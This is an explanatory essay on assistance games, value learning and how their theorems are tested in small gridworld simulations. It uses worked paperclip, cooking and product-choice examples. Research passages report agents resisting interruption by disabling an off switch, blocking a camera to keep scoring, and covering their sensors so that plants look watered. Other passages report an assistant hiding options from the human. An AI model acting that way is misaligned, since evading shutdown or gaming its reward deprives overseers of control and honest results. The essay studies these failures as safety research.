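# Testing theorems about value-learning agents in small simulated worlds

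## Assistance games and what their theorems predict

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards one goal that only the person knows. The machine, called the assistant or, in many papers, the robot, receives the same reward as the person, so it does well only by finding out what the person wants and helping with it. Researchers proposed the model because people misstate what they want, and a capable machine given a fixed goal then pursues the misstatement. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which gave the game its other name, repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

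Researchers have since proved theorems about how the two players should behave and tested some of these theorems in small simulations. Many of these simulations are gridworlds, boards of cells on which an agent moves one step at a time.

### One small grid

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment on a board of 49 squares. A person starts in the centre and has to fetch wood, food or gold. Each square has four doors, and the person must open one to get to the next square. An open door closes after one time step.

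The state is everything about the board that affects what happens next, which here is the person's square and which door is open, if any. That makes 49 × 5 = 245 states. The actions are the moves available, nine for the person (open one of four doors, walk in one of four directions, or pick something up). The reward is a number given for what happens, here −1 each time the person has to open a door. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random with set probabilities. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

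In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and the machine looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a policy and works out what reward would explain it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set is usually large, and it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain the expert's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir concluded that the output should be a probability for each candidate reward rather than a single best guess. Their method also assumes that the expert is trying to earn reward, not exploring, and follows a policy that doesn't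 depend on what has happened so far. A person who is teaching someone violates that last assumption.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to having a machine adopt whatever reward it infers. In their example, people's behaviour in the morning conveys a desire for coffee, which a robot could infer, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. This is easily fixed by giving the robot one permanent objective, to earn reward for the human, and having it treat what it infers as information about that objective.

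They find the other flaw harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if working alone. But making your own coffee efficiently is a poor way of showing someone else how to make it. A person who wanted the robot's help later would point out where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the heating plate, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for. A model in which the robot only watches the person do the task leaves out this teaching and questioning.

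### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore put both parties into one game. It has these parts:

- S, the world states, which both players see.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the assistant. They can differ: on the door board the assistant can only open doors or do nothing.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state given the current one and both actions.
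- Θ, the possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, fixes what the human wants. Only the human observes it, and it does not change during the game.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, a single number that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, meaning the probabilities of each starting state and each θ. Both players know it.
- γ, the discount factor.

A solution is a pair of policies, one per player. Its score is the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … over draws from the prior.

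The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ, say the centre square and gold. The human sees both, but the assistant sees only the square. In each round, both players pick an action, receive the reward and see what the other did, and then the next state is drawn at random. The players choose simultaneously in the 2016 definition, but some later authors let the human go first. For example, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the assistant sees the human's move before choosing its own. Strict turn-taking also fits the original definition, since the player who is waiting can have a do-nothing action.

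The policies in the 2016 definition take past states and actions as inputs, but not past rewards. The assistant doesn't observe the reward it earns, so it has to learn about θ by watching the human.

It does so by Bayes' rule. The assistant's belief b is the probability it gives to each possible θ. When the human takes action a in state s, the assistant multiplies each probability by the chance that a human with that θ would have done the same, then rescales so that the total is one:

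b_new(θ) = b(θ) · P(a | s, θ) / Σ b(θ′) · P(a | s, θ′), with the sum running over every possible θ′.

Suppose the person wants either gold or wood, and the assistant initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5. Gold lies due east and wood to the north-east, so a person who wants wood might also start by going east but more often goes north. The assistant's model of the human gives the east door a probability of 0.9 if the goal is gold and 0.3 if it is wood. The person opens the east door. Multiplying each goal's prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for gold and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for wood, so the probability of gold rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A second step east with the same likelihoods would raise it to 0.9. If the person had started with any other door, the likelihoods would have been 0.1 for gold and 0.7 for wood, and the probability of gold would have dropped to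 0.125.

Everything the assistant learns comes from the three-to-one ratio between 0.9 and 0.3, which is part of its model of the human. If people who want wood actually go east nine times in ten, the assistant has learned nothing from the open door and has no way to detect this.

If the likelihoods hold in the next square too, the person will go east again with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which happens to be 0.75, the same as the assistant's current belief. Whether the assistant should act on that belief depends on how bad a mistake would be. Opening the wrong door is no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant should open the east one. Fern and colleagues also built a kitchen game in which the person has to carry a wrongly fetched ingredient back to the shelf, so the same belief might justify waiting there.

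### Three results about optimal play

Planning for two players who know different things is NEXP-complete in general, and the standard algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is easier because it reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state.

The game can be turned into a problem with one decision-maker by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". The human looks up the true θ in the rule and acts. Only θ is hidden from the coordinator. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs, which is 245 × 3 = 735 for the door board with its three goals.

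The drawback is that the number of rules the coordinator must consider grows quickly with the number of goals the human might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cooking game. At each step, each player prepares one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or nothing. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the pair earns 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise. Under one possible rule, the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, while the assistant prepares bread. With four actions per player and two recipes, there are 4² × 4 = 64 such rules at every step. With ten recipes, there are about 4.2 million. Malik and colleagues avoided searching through them all by computing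 the human's best reply directly during planning, which leaves only the assistant's four actions to search over.

The reduction gives the best the two players could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the same as solving the game for a real person, who hasn't agreed to a plan.

The same paper shows that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief. In such a pair, if two different paths lead to the same square with gold at 0.75, the assistant does the same thing after either. The human's policy also uses the assistant's belief, since what is worth showing depends on what the assistant already thinks.

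*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2016 paper for a simpler model of the human, whose actions depend only on the state and θ. This makes computation easier but drops the dependence on the robot's belief about θ, which the original result keeps. For example, a person with two signals can identify any of four possible goals in two turns, but for some goals the second signal must differ from the first. A fixed rule that ignores the belief would repeat the same signal unless the state recorded the turn.

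The remaining result is that an assistant that has finished learning and now acts alone should behave as though θ equaled its average under the assistant's belief. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a human and an assistant make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the assistant watches, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every θ was equally likely at the start and the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, the assistant believes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/3, with an average of 1/6. The expected worth is then 75 for 90 staples, 50 for 50 of each, and 15 for 90 paperclips, so the assistant should make 90 staples.

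This is different from acting as if the most likely θ were true. Suppose the assistant considers θ = 0 and θ = 1 equally likely. Choosing ninety of either item earns 45 on average, while choosing fifty of each earns 50 for certain. An assistant that knew which value was true would never choose fifty of each.

The result extends one that Ramachandran and Amir proved for inverse reinforcement learning. For any fixed policy, the value is a weighted sum of the states' rewards, and each state's weight depends only on how often and how soon the policy visits it. Averaging the rewards before computing the value therefore gives the same answer as averaging the values afterwards. If the reward is not linear in θ, the assistant has to average the reward rather than θ. The rule no longer determines the best action if the human is still acting, because waiting a turn to observe more may be worth more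 than acting on the average now.

None of this explains how two players could learn an optimal pair of policies through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee for a repeated version of the game. Unlike in the original, θ may change from round to round, on a schedule set in advance, and the assistant sees the reward. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

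### From hidden goals to a human who teaches

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a 2006 paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, preceded the 2016 game. It described an assistant that watches a person pursue an unknown goal, updates its belief over goals by Bayes' rule and helps where it can. A 2014 article with the same title recast this as a "hidden-goal MDP". Laidlaw and colleagues credit both this work and the 2016 game with introducing assistance games.

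Fern and colleagues tried their assistant on twelve computer science graduate students. The computer gave each student a goal and hid it from the assistant. In earlier informal trials, some people who chose their own goals had changed them halfway. One version of the assistant used a default model of a near-optimal user and picked the action with the best expected value, assuming that all doubt about the goal would vanish after one step. The other estimated the value of each action by simulating how the student would finish the task alone afterwards. Neither version planned to gather information.

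On the door board, the simulation-based version cut the students' door-opening by 55% on average and the default version by 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. Even an assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because the student always opened the first door unaided. These savings are relative to the fewest actions an unaided person could need. Nobody measured how many actions the students would have taken unaided, so the figures probably understate the help. In the kitchen, the 2006 paper reports savings of about 40% for both versions with seven recipes, while the 2014 article reports 64% for the simulation-based version and 54% for the default version with eight.

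The students were a small and rather uniform group, but they were real people, and some of them ignored the assistant and stuck to a favourite route. Fern and colleagues tested deeper planning on simulated users instead, programmed from the students' recorded actions. On the door board, savings rose from 54% to 62%, but each action took more than eighty times as much computing time. The researchers were not surprised by the gain, because the assistant planned with the same policy that controlled the simulated user, whereas it would have had only an estimate of a real person's policy.

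They also proved that in a restricted setting, where unwanted help does no harm, an assistant that never looks ahead has regret no greater than the entropy of the goal distribution. Regret is the reward it gives up compared with an assistant that knew the goal. The reason for the bound is easiest to see when the goal fully determines what the person does. The assistant helps with the action it considers most likely. If the person does something else, the assistant can rule out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, it can therefore guess wrong at most three times.

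However, the human has no choices to make in this model, because the definition of a hidden-goal MDP includes the human's policy, along with the board and the rewards. Fern and colleagues describe the human as "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the human's policy part of the solution, which gives the human a reason to teach.

The cooking game shows why that matters. Suppose the human wants soup, which needs both meat and tomatoes. A human who ignores the assistant has no reason to prefer starting with one over the other. But a sandwich contains no tomatoes, so if the human starts with tomatoes while the assistant makes bread, which both recipes use, the assistant can infer the recipe after one step and the two can finish the soup in the next. If the human starts with meat, the bread and meat suit either recipe, and the assistant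 has to guess or wait. With any discounting of late meals, starting with tomatoes earns more shared reward, so nobody needs to program the human to prefer them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that demonstrating a task as an expert would do it alone is not always the best policy for the human.

It also changes how the assistant should interpret the human's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work through a block-building example with two possible target shapes, A and B. At one point, A requires the next block to go at the side, while for B the side and the top are equally good. A human who ignores the assistant always picks the side for A and picks it half the time for B, so a block at the side only doubles the odds of A. If the assistant started with a belief of 0.3 in A, it ends at 0.46 and builds B. When its starting belief in A is below one third, no move by the human can stop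 it from building B, however rational it assumes the human to be. If instead the human always picks the side for A and the top for B, and the assistant expects this, one block is enough to identify the shape.

An assistant might expect a person to be teaching it when the person is just doing the task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier work that raised this worry, and reply that such an assistant at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. The strength of this reply depends on how real people choose their actions, which no theorem about optimal pairs can settle.

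Experimenters have mostly tested four predictions about behaviour:

- Teaching pays: the pair earns more when the human chooses actions partly to inform the assistant.
- An assistant that infers what a person wants can serve that person better than one that obeys every order literally.
- An assistant that is unsure of θ lets the human switch it off.
- Wrongly expecting a teacher costs more than wrongly expecting a human who simply pursues the goal.

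## Turning a theorem into a prediction that a simulation can test

A valid proof guarantees that a theorem holds wherever its assumptions do, so no simulation can overturn it. People still simulate proved results. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, reviewed one year of the journal *Statistics in Medicine* and found a simulation study in 199 of its 264 research articles. The reasons they give for running one include checking the algebra and code behind a new method, finding out whether a result about very large samples is useful for small ones, and seeing how well a method works when its assumptions are wrong.

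These reasons also apply to assistance games. A simulation can show whether a program plays the game correctly, how large and how common an effect is, whether an agent that only approximates the optimal policy still behaves as the theorem requires, and what happens when an assumption fails.

Checking a program requires a case with a known answer, and *How to check a simulation study* (White, Pham and colleagues, 2023) advises building one into every study. If the output disagrees with the known answer, the code is the first thing to check. But White and colleagues add that if carefully checked code keeps giving an unexpected result, the theory may be wrong. A run can't refute a valid proof, but it can prompt someone to reread a proof and find that it is invalid.

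What else a simulation adds depends on the form of the theorem.

### Existence claims: the paperclip game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an expert as a human who earns as much as possible on her own turn and ignores what the assistant will learn from it. They prove that in some games a human does better by not acting as an expert, even though the assistant expects her to. Because the theorem claims only that such games exist, one example is enough to prove it, and theirs is the game of paperclips and staples.

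As before, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, then the assistant makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. On her own turn the human earns 2(1 − θ) for two staples, 1 for one of each, and 2θ for two paperclips. An expert therefore makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. She has no reason to make one of each unless θ is exactly 1/2, where all three choices earn the same.

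Now take an assistant that expects an expert. After two staples, it believes that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average, against 50 for the balanced output, so it makes 90 staples. After two paperclips it makes 90 paperclips, by the same reasoning. After one of each it concludes that θ is 1/2, where 90 of either item would earn 45, so it makes 50 of each. A human who can foresee all this faces the following totals:

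| Human makes | Assistant then makes | Total reward | At θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49 an expert would make two staples. If the human makes one of each instead, she immediately loses 0.02 (she earns 1 rather than 1.02), but the value of the assistant's output rises from 45.9 to 50.

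One of each beats two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats two paperclips when θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). Between those values the human should depart from expert behaviour. The assistant has no reason to change its policy in response. When it sees one of each, it can now infer only that θ is in the interval, but the average is still 1/2. When it sees two staples, the average θ is now about 0.22 rather than 0.25, which makes 90 staples an even better choice. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's.

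The proof is complete, but the same algebra also gives the size of the effect. The interval has a width of 10/92, so it covers about 11% of cases. The gain is just under 5 on either side of θ = 1/2 and falls steadily to zero at the ends of the interval, so it averages 2.5 inside it. Over all values of θ, the average gain is 2.5 × 10/92, or about 0.27. The expert human and her assistant earn 69 on average without any teaching, so the gain is about 0.4% of their reward.

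The same effect looks large when measured as a share of regret. If the assistant had known θ from the start, the pair would have earned about 69.28, so the regret without teaching is only 0.28. Teaching removes 98% of that regret, so the human captures nearly all of the small gain available.

Small changes to the game can matter a great deal. If the assistant could make 60 of each item rather than 50, the human should depart from expert behaviour in about a third of cases, and the average gain would be 2.45, nine times as large. The existence theorem would be the same, so researchers have to look at many games to learn how common and how large the effect is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues went on to test the idea on a grid.

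A program for the paperclip game can also fail if the human does something an expert never would. Suppose the program uses ten values of θ, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. An expert never makes one of each at any of these values, so if the human does, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. One fix is to have the assistant allow for occasional mistakes. If the mistakes follow the same pattern for θ as for 1 − θ, the average after one of each is 1/2 again.

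### Claims about every game

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied games in which each player sees only part of the world. They asked whether an assistant that shares the human's goal would ever keep information from her. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have had the same effects and given her more information.

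One of their results is another existence claim. In their example, a person picks from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her machine. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list, so the best it can do is hide the incompatible ones. Another result is that in every game of this type where the assistant sees nothing the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference.

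Simulating a thousand random games would add little to a proof that covers them all, although a single disagreement would point to a bug or a flawed proof. Measuring something the theorem leaves open is more useful. The theorem implies that interference can be necessary only when the assistant has private information. It does not imply that more private information leads to more interference, which is what Emmons and colleagues hypothesized.

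The test game has five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant can hide products, and the human then chooses from the rest. Hiding a product prevents the human from choosing it, but also means her information about it goes unused. The simulated human is Boltzmann-rational, which means she chooses each available product with probability proportional to exp(β × the number she sees). A higher β makes her more likely to pick the one that looks best to her.

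With 30,000 simulated trials per setting, the researchers found that an assistant with no private numbers lost reward with each product it hid. As it gained private numbers, it did better by hiding more products, up to a point. For a human who always takes the best-looking product, the average rewards follow from algebra:

| Products hidden | No private numbers | Two private numbers | Five private numbers |
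|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The best number to hide rises from none to one and then to two or three. The benefit is modest, at most 0.02 with two private numbers and 0.08 with five.

Emmons and colleagues also varied β from 0.01 to 100 while giving the assistant two private numbers. At β = 0.01, the human chooses almost at random and earns about 1.00 if she sees every product. The assistant can raise this to about 1.21 by hiding all but the product it rates highest, even though it knows less about the products than she does. Hiding the other four is a mistake when the human chooses reliably.

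This experiment supports the hypothesis in one game, but Emmons and colleagues say the trend may not hold in others. It also doesn't quite test the theorem, because the theorem concerns optimal pairs and the simulated human follows a fixed rule, inferring nothing from a product's absence.

### Claims about long play and perfect players

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' 63% guarantee for learning algorithms applies to long play. They proved that the total shortfall from this target over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the guaranteed shortfall per round takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. If the players share a code beforehand that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total grows like √T, and halving the shortfall per round takes about four times as many rounds.

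The bound also depends on the number of actions and on an unspecified constant. If the constant is 1 and each player has two actions, the main term is 4 · T^(3/4) · log(2T). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't exceed 0.63T in any case. The bound only drops below that limit after about 260 million rounds, so it guarantees nothing for shorter games. The algorithms may do far better than their bound, so they are worth running.

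Other theorems assume perfectly rational players. In their block-building example, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one block settles the shape, whatever the assistant believed at first, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. They also computed the assistant's belief for humans with a finite β, and in that case the result depends a great deal on the assistant's initial belief.

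Suppose an assistant expects the human to be teaching, and the human assumes the assistant has a rationality parameter of 1. If the assistant's initial belief in shape A is 0.3, the formulas imply that a block at the side makes A the more likely shape once the human's β is slightly above 1. If the initial belief is 0.01, β has to be about 270. This is because an assistant that is almost certain of shape B will probably build B whatever the human does, so a human who wants B gains only about 0.017 by placing the block on top rather than at the side, on a scale where each correct block earns 1. Only an extraordinarily consistent person would reliably act on such a small difference, so a block at the side from anyone else remains ambiguous.

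Trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, as Turner and Tadepalli point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their behaviour can also change with the amount of training or computation. *AI Risk Demos*, a collection of toy examples, describes an agent on a 5 by 7 board that earns reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first block, but the agent can obstruct the camera with another block and carry on. An agent that learned by trial and error found this trick after perhaps 100,000 attempts. An agent that plans ahead might behave well with 1,000 steps of search and cheat with 10,000, though these two figures are illustrative. This agent has a fixed reward and isn't an assistant, but the same problem arises for any theorem about optimal behaviour. An agent may show the property the theorem predicts only after enough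 search, or may lose it with more search.

Researchers can also train agents to have a property that theory recommends and then measure how close they get. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes gridworld experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be useful while showing no preference for longer or shorter runs. The agents came close to the optimum in both usefulness and indifference to run length. Researchers can establish by argument that this indifference removes one motive for resisting shutdown, but they need experiments to find out whether training produces it.

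### The objection that thought is enough

*Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) introduced nine gridworlds for measuring safe behaviour, as part of a shift from theory towards experiment. Some contributors to AI safety forums think that researchers learn little from such worlds. They argue that anyone can work out what an agent will do in a simple grid without running it, so surprises are rare. To explain the off-switch problem, for example, it is enough to describe the grid. They would prefer worlds rich enough to need a serious model of the human. If modelling the human as Boltzmann-rational causes no trouble, they suspect that the world is too simple to teach researchers much.

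The paperclip game largely supports them, since every number in it came from algebra. But someone still had to do the algebra to find out whether teaching adds 0.27 or 2.45, rather than just that it can help, and few people would guess that changing 50 to 60 multiplies the gain by nine. The algebra is also easy because the players never make mistakes. In the product game, algebra gives the averages for a human who always takes the best-looking product, but a simulation is a much simpler way to get them for intermediate values of β.

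Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, defend simulation more generally, arguing that people are fairly good at imagining simple physical systems but much worse at imagining agents that respond to one another. One of their examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents on a checkerboard move if fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own type. In the run they show, this seemingly mild preference leaves agents in neighbourhoods that are about three-quarters their own type.

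In another example, humans try to develop a language with aliens who want to deceive them. With two words, no meaningful language develops, as most people would expect. With three words, under one model of learning, the outcome is chaotic. The aliens deceive the humans for a while, the humans catch on, and the advantage keeps shifting unpredictably between them.

Both examples differ considerably from an assistance game, which has two players who want the same thing. They are most relevant when the human and the assistant are both learning, because each must adapt to a partner who keeps changing. When a single assistant faces a fixed simulated human on a small board, the forum writers are probably right that a careful person can usually predict the direction of the result. It is harder to predict the size of the result or what a half-trained agent will do.

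We can learn even less about real people from reasoning alone. According to the algebra, a person with θ = 0.49 should make one of each item. To do so, she would have to know how the assistant interprets her choice, foresee that it will respond by making 50 of each, and accept a small loss now. A simulated human does this because a programmer wrote the rule, so only an experiment with people can show whether they do it too.

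### Writing the prediction down

A good prediction is specific enough that a simulation could show it to be wrong. Morris and colleagues recommend planning a simulation study under five headings: its aims, how it generates data, what it tries to estimate, which methods it compares and how it measures their performance. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* lists common faults in published studies, such as vague aims, unclear performance measures and no estimate of the uncertainty from a limited number of runs.

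For a theorem about assistance games, four entries cover most of this. Filled in for the paperclip game, they might read:

- Claim: if the assistant expects an expert, a human who makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 earns more on average than an expert does.
- Assumptions: θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human knows θ and knows how the assistant will respond. The assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule and acts on the average θ.
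- Quantity measured: the teaching human's total reward minus the expert's, averaged over 10,000 random values of θ, with both humans playing every value.
- Failure: an average below 0.25 or above 0.29. Chance alone would produce such a result about three times in a hundred.

Having both humans play the same values of θ greatly reduces the number of games needed, because the reward varies much more with θ than with the human's policy. With shared values, about 45 games are enough for the expected gain to be twice its standard error, compared with about 18,500 games per human if each plays separate random values.

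A failed prediction means different things depending on the kind of prediction. In the paperclip simulation, the correct average can be calculated with algebra, so a wrong average would almost certainly mean a bug. If the best number of products to hide had stayed the same or fallen as the assistant gained private numbers, Emmons and colleagues' hypothesis would have been wrong, but their theorem would still hold because it doesn't imply the hypothesis. If volunteers with θ = 0.49 kept making two staples, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem would still be true, but designers could no longer assume that people choose their actions with the assistant's interpretation in mind.

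## Building the small world and solving it

After writing down the prediction, a researcher needs a world in which it could fail and needs to know what the best possible assistant would do there. These needs conflict because most features that make a world more interesting also make it harder to solve.

### Choices that decide what a world can show

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) uses a board of 25 cells on which the effect of most design choices is easy to see. Ten objects of two kinds lie on the board. A simulated human, called the principal, knows which kind to collect, and the assistant doesn't. Both start in the centre and move at the same time, and the episode (one play of the game) ends after ten steps. The pair gains 1 point when either of them picks up an object of the right kind and loses 1 point for an object of the wrong kind.

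The time limit largely determines how much an assistant can add. In ten steps, a principal trained to work alone earned 4.0 on average, and a pair whose assistant also saw the target kind earned 4.9. An assistant that has to learn the target itself can therefore add up to about 0.9. With a much longer limit, the principal could collect everything alone, and even a perfect assistant would look useless. In a second version, Woodward and colleagues subtracted 0.4 from the reward for each move the principal made. The principal alone then earned 1.2 and the pair with the informed assistant earned 4.0, so the room for improvement grew to 2.8 on the same board.

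A world with fewer cells can have more states. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, built a maze of 49 cells in which a human steers a cart towards three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3. The assistant doesn't know where the rewards are, but it can unlock two doors at each step. Each reward disappears once the cart reaches it, so there are 8 combinations of remaining rewards and 49 × 8 = 392 states. The 25-cell board has 25 positions for each player and 2¹⁰ combinations of remaining objects, so it has 25 × 25 × 2¹⁰ = 640,000 states.

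The number of possible goals determines how gradual the learning can be. With two equally likely goals, the assistant can learn the right one from a single move, in which case it never has to act while only 70% sure. In the maze, there are more than 100,000 ways to put the three rewards in different cells. Most published assistance games have been closer to the two-goal case. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of goals in earlier work at fewer than 20, compared with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in their own Minecraft building game.

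Restricting what the players can see can create behaviour that would be unnecessary on a fully visible board. In another of Woodward and colleagues' experiments, each player saw only the adjacent cells, and all the objects lay around the edge. The trained assistant walked with the principal until the principal's actions revealed the target, then went off to collect objects by itself. On the fully visible board, the assistant could watch the principal from anywhere, so it had no reason to follow.

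The order of play can decide whether teaching is possible. In a one-round game with simultaneous moves, the assistant has to act before it can learn anything from the human. If the human moves first, one round is enough for teaching. In the maze, the assistant goes first. It commits to a rule for unlocking doors, the human sees the rule and plans a route, and the assistant learns from the route. This order is better for testing whether an assistant can choose informative situations than for testing whether humans teach.

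Finally, an agent that trains on one fixed layout may memorise a route. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two agents for a million steps on a board with a bridge across a lake of lava, then moved the bridge by one cell. Reaching the far side gave a reward of 50, minus 1 per step. On the altered board, the agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5. In some runs the agent went straight at the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Woodward and colleagues guarded against memorisation by scoring their agents on 100 tasks they had not met in training.

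### A score that the agent cannot see

The lava board is one of the nine gridworlds that Leike and his co-workers built. Each board is at most 10 by 10, the agent can move in four directions, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The suite is a useful model for other tests because each world has two scores. The agent learns from a reward function, while a separate performance function, which the agent never observes, measures how well it did what the designers wanted. In four of the worlds the two functions are identical and the difficulty has another source, as with the lava. In the other five they differ, so an agent can earn a high reward while behaving badly.

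One of these five worlds is about an off switch. The agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal, and a cell on the way stops it with probability one half. A stopped agent stays there until the episode ends, losing 1 per step. The agent can avoid this by taking a longer route and first stepping on a button that disables the interruption. The performance function counts only the episodes without an interruption, and in those, pressing the button only makes the route longer.

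Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the detour adds four. An agent that ignores the button earns 50 − 10 = 40 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average reward of −30. An agent that presses it earns 36 every time, so the reward favours pressing by 66 points. On the hidden score, ignoring the button gets 40 and pressing it gets 36, so ignoring it is better by 4 points.

Leike and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't. In four of the other worlds, both agents earned high rewards but scored poorly on performance. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, but both agents instead put a bucket over their heads, which makes every plant look watered.

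These agents were ordinary reinforcement learners with a fixed reward, no human to learn from and no uncertainty about the goal, so their failures are not evidence about value learners. Leike and colleagues mentioned uncertainty about the reward as one proposed remedy for the off-switch problem but did not test it. They left reward-learning problems out of the suite because these were harder to express as gridworlds.

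The two-score design also works well in assistance games, where the experimenter can calculate the score from the true θ and hide both from the assistant. Leaks are easy to overlook. If the assistant on the 25-cell board saw the +1 or −1 after the first pickup, it would know the target kind without watching the principal. Woodward and colleagues withheld rewards until the end of each episode, and the target changed between episodes. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse, the assistant sees the reward after every round. This is reasonable for a theorem about learning in general, but it would spoil a test of whether an assistant learns from what the human does.

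A hidden score may also fail to distinguish unsafe behavior from inefficiency. In the off-switch world, an agent loses 4 points for disabling the switch and the same number for wandering for four extra steps, so it is worth recording directly whether the agent disabled the switch.

### Worlds built around one behaviour

Some researchers design each world to bring out a single behaviour. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) does this for several behaviours, including asking the human a question only when the answer matters. Emmons and colleagues cite it for the point that teaching and learning emerge as optimal solutions to an assistance game, whereas some earlier algorithms made teaching an explicit objective.

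Even in a very small world, the best assistant can be one that asks questions selectively. Suppose an assistant fetches a drink for someone who is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and asking subtracts 0.2 from the reward. In half of all episodes the coffee has run out. When both drinks are available, asking earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and guessing earns 0.5 on average, so the assistant should ask. When only tea is left, it will bring tea whatever the answer, so asking would only lower the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.3. The best assistant averages 0.65. One that always asks before looking in the cupboard averages 0.55, and one that never asks averages 0.5.

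The obvious criticism is that the designer built the result into the world, because any cost of asking between 0 and 0.5 would produce selective questions. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* raises a similar concern about *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), which studies assistants for people who are still learning what they like. The review, written by a co-author of the paper, says that its setting "may be so simplified as to be uninteresting".

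I think a world like this can still be worth running if the agent has to discover the behaviour through training and could fail to discover it.

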